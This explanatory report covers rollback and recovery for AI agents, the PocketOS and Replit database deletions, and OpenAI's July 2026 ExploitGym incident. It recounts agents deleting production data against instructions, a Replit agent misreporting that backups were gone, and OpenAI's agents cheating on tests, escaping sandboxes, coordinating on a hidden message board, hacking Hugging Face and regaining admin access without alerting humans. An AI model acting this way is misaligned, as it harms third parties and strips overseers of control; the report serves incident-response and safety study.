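*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. An action is reversible if another action can undo it exactly. For example, an agent can reverse a change to a price file if it kept the old version. An action is compensable if it can't be undone exactly but a later action can leave an acceptable result, such as issuing a credit note for an invoice. An action is irreversible if it has no such remedy or the remedy costs too much. Deleting an account is irreversible if nobody has another copy of the data. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, don't need to be undone.

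Strictly speaking, the invoice is also irreversible, because a later message can't change the fact that the customer has seen it. The middle category is still useful, because businesses routinely issue credit notes to correct invoices.

Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to change course depends on how reversible its past actions are, and that a better model cannot remove this limit. The argument follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it means that somebody has to change an agent's tools to make its mistakes easier to repair. If the company's software hid deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, the deletion could be undone during that time, whichever model ran the agent.

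They also propose a way to compare tasks before starting them:

reversibility ratio = read-only and reversible tools ÷ all available tools

An agent that can read files, edit files, send invoices and delete accounts has a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least half of its actions will be difficult or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. It may edit files a thousand times for every account it deletes, though that one deletion may matter more than all the edits.

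### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Crane, wrote a detailed account before the data was recovered (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, it encountered a credential mismatch and responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Within nine seconds, the deletion erased the production database and the volume's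 backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

Crane restored the newest backup PocketOS could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still billing recent customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data.

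The data the AI agent deleted could be recovered. On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had reported the data recovered (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) agrees and adds that the customer is running again "with all their data". Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. The agent's command had also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard.

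The host and the customer agree that the database was recovered, although neither describes checking it record by record. The recovery could not undo the weekend's disruption. The rental companies had been working from the old backup since Saturday, so somebody presumably had to merge their new bookings with the recovered database, though Abdelwahab does not discuss this.

Railway then changed its tools as Zhai and colleagues recommend. Its dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent had used, carried them out immediately. The programming interface now has the same delay.

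### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

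The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. Both statements were wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a later post in which Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so it is unclear how much the rollback function contributed. Neither outlet reports how many records were recovered.

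Replit's documentation could have answered whether a rollback reverts database changes. The Stack (2025) quotes a passage that lists them among the things a rollback reverts, along with the AI's conversation. Anyone who wants to investigate should therefore save the conversation before rolling back.

Lemkin told Fortune that, now that he knows more about how AI systems invent things, he thinks he should have challenged the agent's claim. A language model can write that backups were destroyed without having tried to restore one. Crane also asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is plausible, but the model wrote it afterwards, and it is not a record of what caused the command.

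In the PocketOS case, the misleading evidence came from the host. Its dashboard showed no usable backups, and its documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. People who wrongly believe a loss is irreversible settle for a worse recovery. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings by hand while a better copy existed at another site.

A claim that deleted data cannot be restored is usually easy to test. The team can stop anything that might overwrite the data, ask the host about copies that customers cannot see, and try a restore on a separate system. Claims that data can be restored also need testing, before anything goes wrong. If PocketOS had practised recovering its database without the original volume, it would have found that the backups inside that volume were useless.

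Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and improve its rollback system. It was also building a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss changes.

### Preparing to recover

Both companies recovered using copies their hosts already had. Few researchers have built more deliberate recovery into agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, the fewest for any stage the survey examines, and that count includes systems that merely correct a fact in the agent's memory. Ding and colleagues consider reversal of outside effects, such as payments, rarer still. They do not claim that their collection is complete,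 and because it consists mainly of research, it offers little evidence of how many companies keep good backups.

One of the more complete designs appeared three months later. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine saved copies of the agent's own computer with a log of its effects elsewhere:

1. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains its files and running programs. Between actions, Planarian can save whatever has changed there since the last checkpoint.
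2. When the agent uses a supported outside service, its request passes through Planarian, which records how to reverse the effect. For a database, it saves the old values as part of the transaction that changes them.
3. To roll back, Planarian restores the sandbox and carries out the recorded reversals.
4. It then gives the agent a description of the restored state and of what went wrong in the abandoned attempt.

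The second step prevents a mismatch that ordinary sandbox checkpoints allow. If an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report on its changes, restoring only the sandbox removes the report but leaves the database changed. But Planarian can reverse an effect only if the outside service offers a way to undo it. Restoring old values can also wipe out later changes, as with the bank account that the failed saga had paid into.

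The fourth step matters because an agent that has no record of its first attempt may repeat the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem. Its system keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt, such as a route that turned out to be blocked, but discards statements about the current state, such as "the door is open", which the rollback may have made false.

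Choosing how far to go back is also difficult. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run and became visible after a median gap of another 67% of the run. A checkpoint from shortly before the visible failure would therefore usually contain the fault. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

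*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two other systems that rely more on compensations. SagaLLM adapts the database sagas of the 1980s by having a language model write the compensations when it plans the task. STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes a batch of them if a measure of severity gets worse.

Zhai and colleagues' system, the Revision Absorber, handles cases where users change their instructions partway through a task. It looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot be exactly undone, then goes back to just before that action. Suppose the user corrects the price after the office agent has e-mailed the invoice but before it has deleted the account. If the work before the invoice is still valid, the agent keeps it, compensates for the invoice and continues from there. Restarting the task would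 waste the earlier work and still leave the customer with the wrong invoice.

### Checking before the agent acts

POLAR itself acts earlier. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and gives each step of that sequence a score between 0 and 1. The scores come from a hand-written inventory of the agent's tools. An exact reversal scores the inventory author's confidence in it. A compensation scores less:

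score = confidence × (1 − loss)

An irreversible action scores 0, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the tests, POLAR refused any action that scored below 0.80. To illustrate with invented figures, the office agent's file edit might score 0.95. If the author is 90% confident that a credit note offsets an invoice and puts the loss at 0.3, the invoice scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Deleting the account scores 0. POLAR would allow the edit and refuse the invoice and the deletion.

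That rule is very strict for a business that needs to send invoices. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, measuring reward, the benchmark's score for completing tasks correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B on the airline tasks, average reward rose from 0.291 without a safety check to 0.473 with POLAR. For the stronger gpt-oss-120B on the retail tasks, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The drop may be because retail customers often want things that cannot be undone, although Kang and colleagues have not established this. They note that reward does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

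Asking the user before an irreversible action seems more sensible than always refusing. POLAR has a version that asks, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the version that refuses. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary apps through the screen. TaskVM shows users which actions are reversible, compensable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it previews the steps it would restore and flags effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

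Yang and colleagues had 37 people compare TaskVM with a chat interface while watching replays with the same outcomes. Participants reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM, but the study could not show whether the display helps people recover more after a real failure. Greater trust is also an improvement only if the labels are right.

### Tests in which the effects are known

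| System | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian, by Guo and colleagues | The video game Mario | The same kind of agent without saved states | 15 times the game score |
| Planarian | System and database administration | Running without state management | 1–3% more time to complete tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Three benchmarks of long tasks | Other ways of correcting agents | Average success rate up to 6.57 points higher |
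| Revision Absorber, by Zhai and colleagues | 1,008 runs of planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports | Starting again from the beginning | Similar quality, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps |
| POLAR, by Kang and colleagues | 18 pairings of model and business, with 150 attempts each | No safety check | Higher average reward in 8 of the 18 |

The Mario result shows the value of being able to retry, but it has little to do with repairing harm, because a game has no customers to affect and loading a saved game restores everything in it. The administration tests are more relevant because they include a remote database. They suggest that the overhead of keeping checkpoints and logs does not justify going without them.

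The Revision Absorber has the cleanest comparison, but Zhai and colleagues simulated its tools and labelled each one in advance. POLAR also depends on someone having described every tool correctly. These tests are good evidence of what recovery software can do when the effects of each action are already known, but much weaker evidence of what it can do when an agent uses an unfamiliar service.

Nobody at PocketOS had that knowledge. Crane did not know what the token allowed, and the agent was working on a staging task when its command reached production. A volume deletion could be reversed for 48 hours if made through the dashboard, but took effect immediately if made through the programming interface. An inventory based on the dashboard would therefore have labelled the command reversible and let the agent go ahead.

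### The restored agent that acts twice

Restoring an agent can itself cause harm. Suppose the office agent's software saves a checkpoint at 10:00. At 10:02 the agent e-mails invoice 118, and at 10:03 the software crashes and restores the checkpoint. The agent now has no record of the invoice, so it sends another, perhaps numbered 119. The customer receives two genuine-looking invoices and may pay both. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents duplicated an action in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of ten without one.

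Database designers faced this problem with cash machines and addressed it by saving enough information before each output. Online services also discard duplicates, much as Gray's numbered list did, by having programs attach a label called an idempotency key to each request. But Wang and colleagues note that when an agent retries, its model generates a new request instead of resending a stored one. The new request may have different wording, details and label.

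A better approach is to keep the record outside the agent's memory, where a restore cannot erase it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab, which gives a restored agent saved responses instead of repeating actions the agent has already completed. When the office agent tries to send its invoice again, such a system could reply that the invoice has already been sent, but it would first have to recognise that invoices 118 and 119 are for the same transaction.

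Agents also repeat actions when nothing has been restored. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agents write short programs that may each make several changes. If a program fails on its third step, any changes made by the first two steps remain, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again.

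Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 such failures and compared the apps' databases before and after. They confirmed that a change had survived in 145 cases and could judge the outcome in 143. In 30 of these, the agent's attempt to recover did harm that remained at the end of the run. They estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% range of 15.6% to 34.4%, after adjusting for how they chose the sample.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. Four destroyed data, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the agent started. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a shopping app, and most came from older or smaller models, so the rate for the best current agents could be quite different. Still, the failures came from ordinary errors in the agents' own programs, and nobody had planted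 them.

Trofimov and Novikov then looked at ways to catch the repeats. In a pilot with 17 of the failures, they had a small model label its own requests so that software could block duplicates. Harmful recoveries fell only from six to five, and there were seven when the software also forced every change through the labelling system. The model kept giving new labels to the same operation.

Software can instead compare the content of requests. On the recorded runs, this would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. But in 30 runs, 23 of which involved no harm, it would also have matched changes that the task required. If an agent empties a cart and then needs to add the same product again, the second request is legitimate even though it is identical to the first. Content matching also cannot catch a wrong order the first time the agent places it.

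Trofimov and Novikov therefore suggest limiting what an agent may change during recovery and comparing the resulting state with what the user asked for. Another option is to hold back all of a program's changes until the whole program succeeds, much as Gray postponed cash payments until a transaction was complete. They did not test these ideas. Holding changes back would prevent many half-finished tasks, but it fails when the agent needs a real reply, such as an order number from a supplier, before it can continue.

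## What happened when OpenAI repaired its servers and restarted its agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a server that its agents had broken into, restarted the agents, and lost control of them again within a day. Hundreds of them then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents on its own servers, so it could stop every agent and rebuild every machine, which should have made it easier for OpenAI to recover from a mistake than for most companies.

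The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but all the agents downloaded software packages from the same internal server, which ran a program called Artifactory. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

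The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside review based on the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

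### The timeline

All times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent posted messages on a shared board and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for open network connections | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
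| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy use by agents | Responders found an unauthorised administrator-level compromise and took the server offline |
| 6 July | A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 | Responders moved traffic to it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet at 00:06 and later set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this until after 19 July |
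| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity at 12:03 | Responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

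OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff who investigated it on 27 June found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Another team had noticed signs of the board in May. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach them.

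Hugging Face noticed the attack first. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

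OpenAI stopped the test more than five hours after the alert that finally led it to do so. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, including security credentials, from an OpenAI store and took control of an underlying machine.

### What the first repair restored

The first repair went well as a response to an outage. Responders saved the old server's storage before replacing it, which preserved evidence. They closed the known route to administrator rights, removed the login that all the agents had shared, and limited what agents could ask the server to do. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. The rebuilt server was online less than six hours after responders opened a security incident.

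At 12:56 on 6 July, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. These rejections were a good early sign, but they did not prove that every route was closed, and agents found another route within 36 hours.

The rebuild also erased the message board, and OpenAI calls the erasure a "side effect". An earlier account in Fortune (2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI executives, gave the impression that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and deliberately stopped agents from posting them. If OpenAI had set out to end the communication, it would have had a reason to check whether the messages resumed.

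### What the first repair left in place

After rebuilding a clean server, OpenAI ran the same models on the same test. Its research model had been in training while agents could use the original message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later searched records of one training run and found that agents had increasingly tried to probe the surrounding systems and had communicated in seriously unauthorised ways more often, such as by sharing data with other agents. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the model may have learned it. Mowshowitz argues in *What Happened* that rebuilding the server while letting the models continue training was "utterly insane".

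The agents did not need the old messages to start again. Wijk and colleagues traced the main new board to an agent with an impossible task. While looking for a way to cheat, the agent noticed that other agents were using the same server and left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

It is harder to tell how much of this behaviour came from training, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose there. The test gave agents a reason to look for help, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. About 5% of the agents in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public, though here it ran with fewer safeguards. A different model might have behaved similarly if OpenAI had given it the same tasks and shared server.

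Rolling back the research model might not have been enough either. In the training run that OpenAI examined, unauthorised communication became more serious over time, but its rate stayed roughly constant. An earlier version might therefore have shared less sensitive information while still looking for other agents. Although OpenAI had a clean version of the server to restore, it had no version of the model that it knew to be safe for this test.

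OpenAI restarted the test before it had fully explained the first compromise, repeating Google's mistake with its Home speakers in 2017. Its responders had explained how agents gained administrator rights but not why agents in separate sandboxes were working together, and the leaders of the response did not know this needed explaining.

Agents then left new material on the rebuilt server, and it remained after they stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down, but do not know what. After 13 July, later agents found the board and adopted methods the earlier ones had developed. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found security keys left on the server and used them to regain administrator access.

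### The second response

On 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and started rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. It initially denied agents all outbound network access, and eventually removed Artifactory from the environment where they ran.

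Credentials helped show that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found that storage account and the address of OpenAI's server.

This time OpenAI dealt with the models as well. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family and locking away the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. But on 29 July it had to shut down another checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI needed six more days after 23 July to find and stop this checkpoint, even though it had its own training records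 and controlled the servers, and tracing derivatives outside a laboratory is much harder.

Locking the model away also limited the investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not question it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. They could read what the agents had written during the incident but could not run the model again to see, for example, whether it would attack another company if its tasks were solvable.

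The response also slowed OpenAI's other work. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

### What nobody could rebuild

| What the agents affected | Possible repair | What the repair could not restore |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Hugging Face's servers | Wipe and rebuild them | The time lost to the attack and the repair |
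| Passwords, keys and other credentials | Replace them | The secrecy of anything agents read while the old ones worked |
| Private data and source code | Delete the known copies | Certainty that no other copies exist |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process data for its live service. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private file belonging to a user. They also put some private data, part of it encrypted, in public areas of Hugging Face's site. Deleting those public files would not remove any copies that people had already downloaded, and OpenAI does not report whether anyone had downloaded them.

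Some of the damage was limited. Agents changed a copy of Hugging Face's source code and proposed adding the changes to the main version, but they never reached the live service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The outcome could have been worse if the agents had tried to disrupt Hugging Face instead of searching it for help with a test.

### What the independent review adds

Wijk and colleagues describe the incident's scale much more clearly than OpenAI does. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But when Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' work, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried, so OpenAI had to detect the problem without the agents'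 help.

OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude in their review that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could make cheating look legitimate. If so, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking it.

The two accounts agree that OpenAI erased the first board on 6 July and allowed tests to restart the next day. They are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI for information about the erasure and saw only one agent's record from before it. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the review. The review is therefore good evidence of what agents did after the restart, but it cannot settle whether OpenAI's staff should have allowed the restart.

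Even the record of events after the restart has weaknesses. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it, though Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely. There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Agents running that model had joined the attack, and the three could not rule out that it had misled them.

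In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) divides the events into three episodes and notes that the review examined only the second. The third was the takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Patel considers even more worrying. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of that episode.

### Was this an ordinary security failure?

There is a strong case that ordinary security practice would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared server. Ordinary security tools raised the alerts on 27 June and 19 July. A cautious security team that found an unauthorised administrator account would also want to know who created it before reconnecting the server. If OpenAI had kept its tests paused until it knew, these agents could not have attacked Hugging Face that week.

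OpenAI also first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue", as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company later concluded that because the models' tasks were hard, they had turned to strategies their developers did not want.

After an outside intruder breaks into a server, the owner can repair it by closing the route and replacing the passwords, then return to work. In July 2026, the intruders were the agents doing OpenAI's work, so resuming that work meant running agents again. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them after repairing the server, and those with impossible tasks had the same reason as before to look for a way out.

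*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar behaviour earlier in the year, when another group of OpenAI's agents used an outside website as a message board. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that it can also reduce the risk by changing how its models behave. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. This is encouraging for ChatGPT, but less useful for tests that deliberately remove safeguards. Those tests still need secure sandboxes and someone to stop them when the agents get out.

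### How much of this is hindsight?

The alert on 27 June may have looked less alarming at the time than it does now. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep from one of them might not have seemed unusual. OpenAI has not reported how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that its report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff considered stopping the test and rejected the idea for a good reason.

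OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge the early decisions. Its technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

The restart seems to deserve the harsher judgement. By 5 July responders knew that somebody had obtained administrator rights without permission, and they revoked the agents' credentials, so they apparently suspected the agents. Others in the company already knew about the message board. Even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, staff could have seen that the agents had crossed a boundary and might do so again.

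OpenAI had also received a more general warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had e-mailed executives months earlier because they thought OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible. The employees had identified one of the weaknesses that allowed the attack to continue, though they had not predicted the attack itself.

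### Who can now stop a test or restart it

OpenAI has promised to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The procedure will set triggers for escalating an incident according to its severity, including attempts to get around restrictions and unauthorised communication between agents. A message board like the one staff saw in May should therefore lead to an escalation even if no server has failed. OpenAI will also specify which teams must respond and name the people with authority to pause work, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

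On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff did not think they needed to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building tools to halt a particular kind of test across the whole company, and to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

The new rule makes sense because a pause usually costs much less than a breach. If pausing a test cost $100,000 and ignoring a real escape cost $10 million (both invented figures), pausing would be cheaper on average whenever the alert had more than a 1% chance of being real. Frequent false alerts would still be expensive, and staff might start dismissing alerts too quickly. OpenAI has not published a false-alert rate for the new system.

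The alerts will come partly from software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI calculates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve the monitoring it applied in its investigation, so success on the same incident is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the 27 June alert had already given OpenAI two weeks to act.

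The promised rules on restarting may matter most, because OpenAI had already stopped its tests once before the attack. OpenAI now restarts work case by case, with network and instruction restrictions, monitoring and review. It has not published which questions about an earlier incident its staff must answer before approving a restart.

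## What should investigators establish first when nothing can be restored?

When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July 2026, its responders knew how agents had gained administrator rights on its server but not why agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating, which turned out to matter more.

When a rollback works, an incident team needs to know only which change to undo and can leave its other questions for later. If no rollback can end the harm, some of those questions become urgent, because their answers will soon be impossible to get or too late to use.

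### An order of questions

Investigators can reasonably start with the question where a day's delay in getting the answer would do the most harm. A system may delete a log at midnight, and a warning about Thursday's court hearing is useless on Friday, but the cause of a fault will usually be the same the next day.

The order below is inferred from applying this rule to the cases so far. It is not an established standard, and a handful of incidents can test it only roughly.

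| Question | What the team can do with the answer | What a day's delay can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is harm still spreading? | Stop it or slow it down | Another day of harm |
| What evidence will soon vanish? | Save it | The evidence |
| Who and what is affected? | Decide whom to contact | People go on relying on something faulty |
| Who can still protect themselves? | Warn them | Their chance to act |
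| What can the response not reach? | Put effort into reaching more, or into defences | Work in the wrong place |
| What caused it? | Prevent a repeat | Usually little, until somebody restarts the system |
| Where else is the same cause present? | Find other incidents | Harm that nobody has noticed yet |

The order matters when a team has too few people to work on several of these at once. A rough answer will often do. For example, Crane did not need a full list of missing bookings to warn the car rental companies that used PocketOS. They needed to know before Saturday morning that their records were unreliable, so that they could look up the day's customers some other way. That warning would have been much more useful to them than a complete list on Monday.

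Investigators should find out what they can't reach before they look for the cause, because that determines where they should work next. For example, once Microsoft knew that other people had copies of VibeVoice, understanding the misuse better would not have brought the copies back, but warning people about cloned voices might still have helped some of them.

"Where else?" is the hardest question to place in the order. It comes last because investigators can't search for a cause elsewhere until they have identified it. But people elsewhere may have been harmed without knowing it yet, and each day of delay matters to them. OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website, described below, became known only because OpenAI asked this question about a different incident.

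### How this differs from outage and security practice

In an ordinary outage, engineers detect the problem, mitigate it, and then look for the cause. They also estimate how many users the outage affected and notify them, but most users only need to wait. Preserving evidence is less urgent too, since engineers can usually run the faulty release again. The longer list above is for incidents in which waiting doesn't help the user and the team can't reproduce what happened.

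Security teams already work on most of the items listed above. Many of them follow SP 800-61, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 3, published in April 2025, sorts their work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Responding to an incident includes preserving data about it, estimating its size, finding its root cause, notifying the people concerned and containing the damage. The guide doesn't rank these tasks by urgency, so the order above is compatible with it.

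One difference is that NIST's last function, recovery, means restoring systems and operations, which suits an organisation after an attack on its own servers. It is less useful to a developer whose model is on thousands of other people's computers, so the list has a separate question about what the response cannot reach.

The other difference is that the harm can happen in somebody else's system. A company that suffers a break-in usually has both the damaged system and its logs. When an AI agent breaks into another organization's system, the developer has a record of what the agent did, while the victim has the damaged system and may not know anything is wrong. Neither can investigate properly without the other, so the developer's decision about when to contact the victim affects both the victim and the investigation.

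### What to save before it disappears

Computer forensics has an old rule that investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The table applies this rule to AI incidents, mostly by inference from the earlier cases.

| Evidence | How a team can lose it | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's conversation and working memory | Restoring or restarting the agent | Export them before touching anything |
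| Files and running programs in a sandbox | Deleting the sandbox | Disconnect it, pause it and copy it |
| The model version, system prompt and settings | A routine update | Lock away a copy that investigators can still run |
| Material that agents left on shared servers | Rebuilding the servers | Copy the storage, then read it before restarting |
| Logs on an outsider's system | The owner's normal deletion schedule | Ask the owner to suspend deletion |
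| What staff and users remember | Time, or a resignation | Interview them early |

Saving the original record matters more with AI than with most software, because an agent may act differently when rerun, and the websites it visited may have changed. A second run can show that a behaviour is possible, but not what the agent did the first time.

Stopping the harm can conflict with keeping the evidence. The quickest way to stop an agent may be to delete the machine it runs on, which also deletes its files. Disconnecting the machine from the network stops most outside harm and leaves the files intact. The team should prepare this option in advance so that nobody has to choose between stopping an active attack and saving a log. Anyone who does face that choice should stop the attack.

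The team also has to read what it saves. OpenAI's responders copied the old server's storage in July, but the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board when the tests resumed.

Evidence on other people's systems is the easiest to forget. Suppose a website keeps its access logs for 60 days and an agent breaks in on 18 June. If the developer discovers the break-in on 12 August and tells the owner that day, the owner has five days to save the logs from 18 June. If the developer waits until 10 September, those logs will have been gone for 24 days. Developers who finish investigating before they notify the owner can therefore lose evidence they need.

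### When reach matters more than speed

The harm formula for published models can also show when investigators should put reach ahead of speed. If *t* is the day of the response and *T* is the number of days the harm would otherwise last, the formula becomes:

harm = rate × *t* + rate × residual exposure × (*T* − *t*)

Suppose a flawed model causes 100 units of harm a day for 365 days (these numbers are invented). The developer responds on day 12 and reaches 30% of the copies, leaving a residual exposure of 70%.

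| Response | Harm before it | Harm after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12, reaching 30% | 1,200 | 24,710 | 25,910 |
| Day 11, reaching 30% | 1,100 | 24,780 | 25,880 |
| Day 12, reaching 40% | 1,200 | 21,180 | 22,380 |
| Day 12, reaching everything | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Day 11, reaching everything | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |

Responding a day earlier saves 30 units, while reaching 40% of the copies instead of 30% saves 3,530. In general, each day saves the daily rate multiplied by the share of copies reached, so responding faster helps little if the developer can reach few of them. If the developer can already reach every copy, only speed can be improved, and each day saves the full 100 units. This is usually the case for a web service, where engineers are right to prioritize speed.

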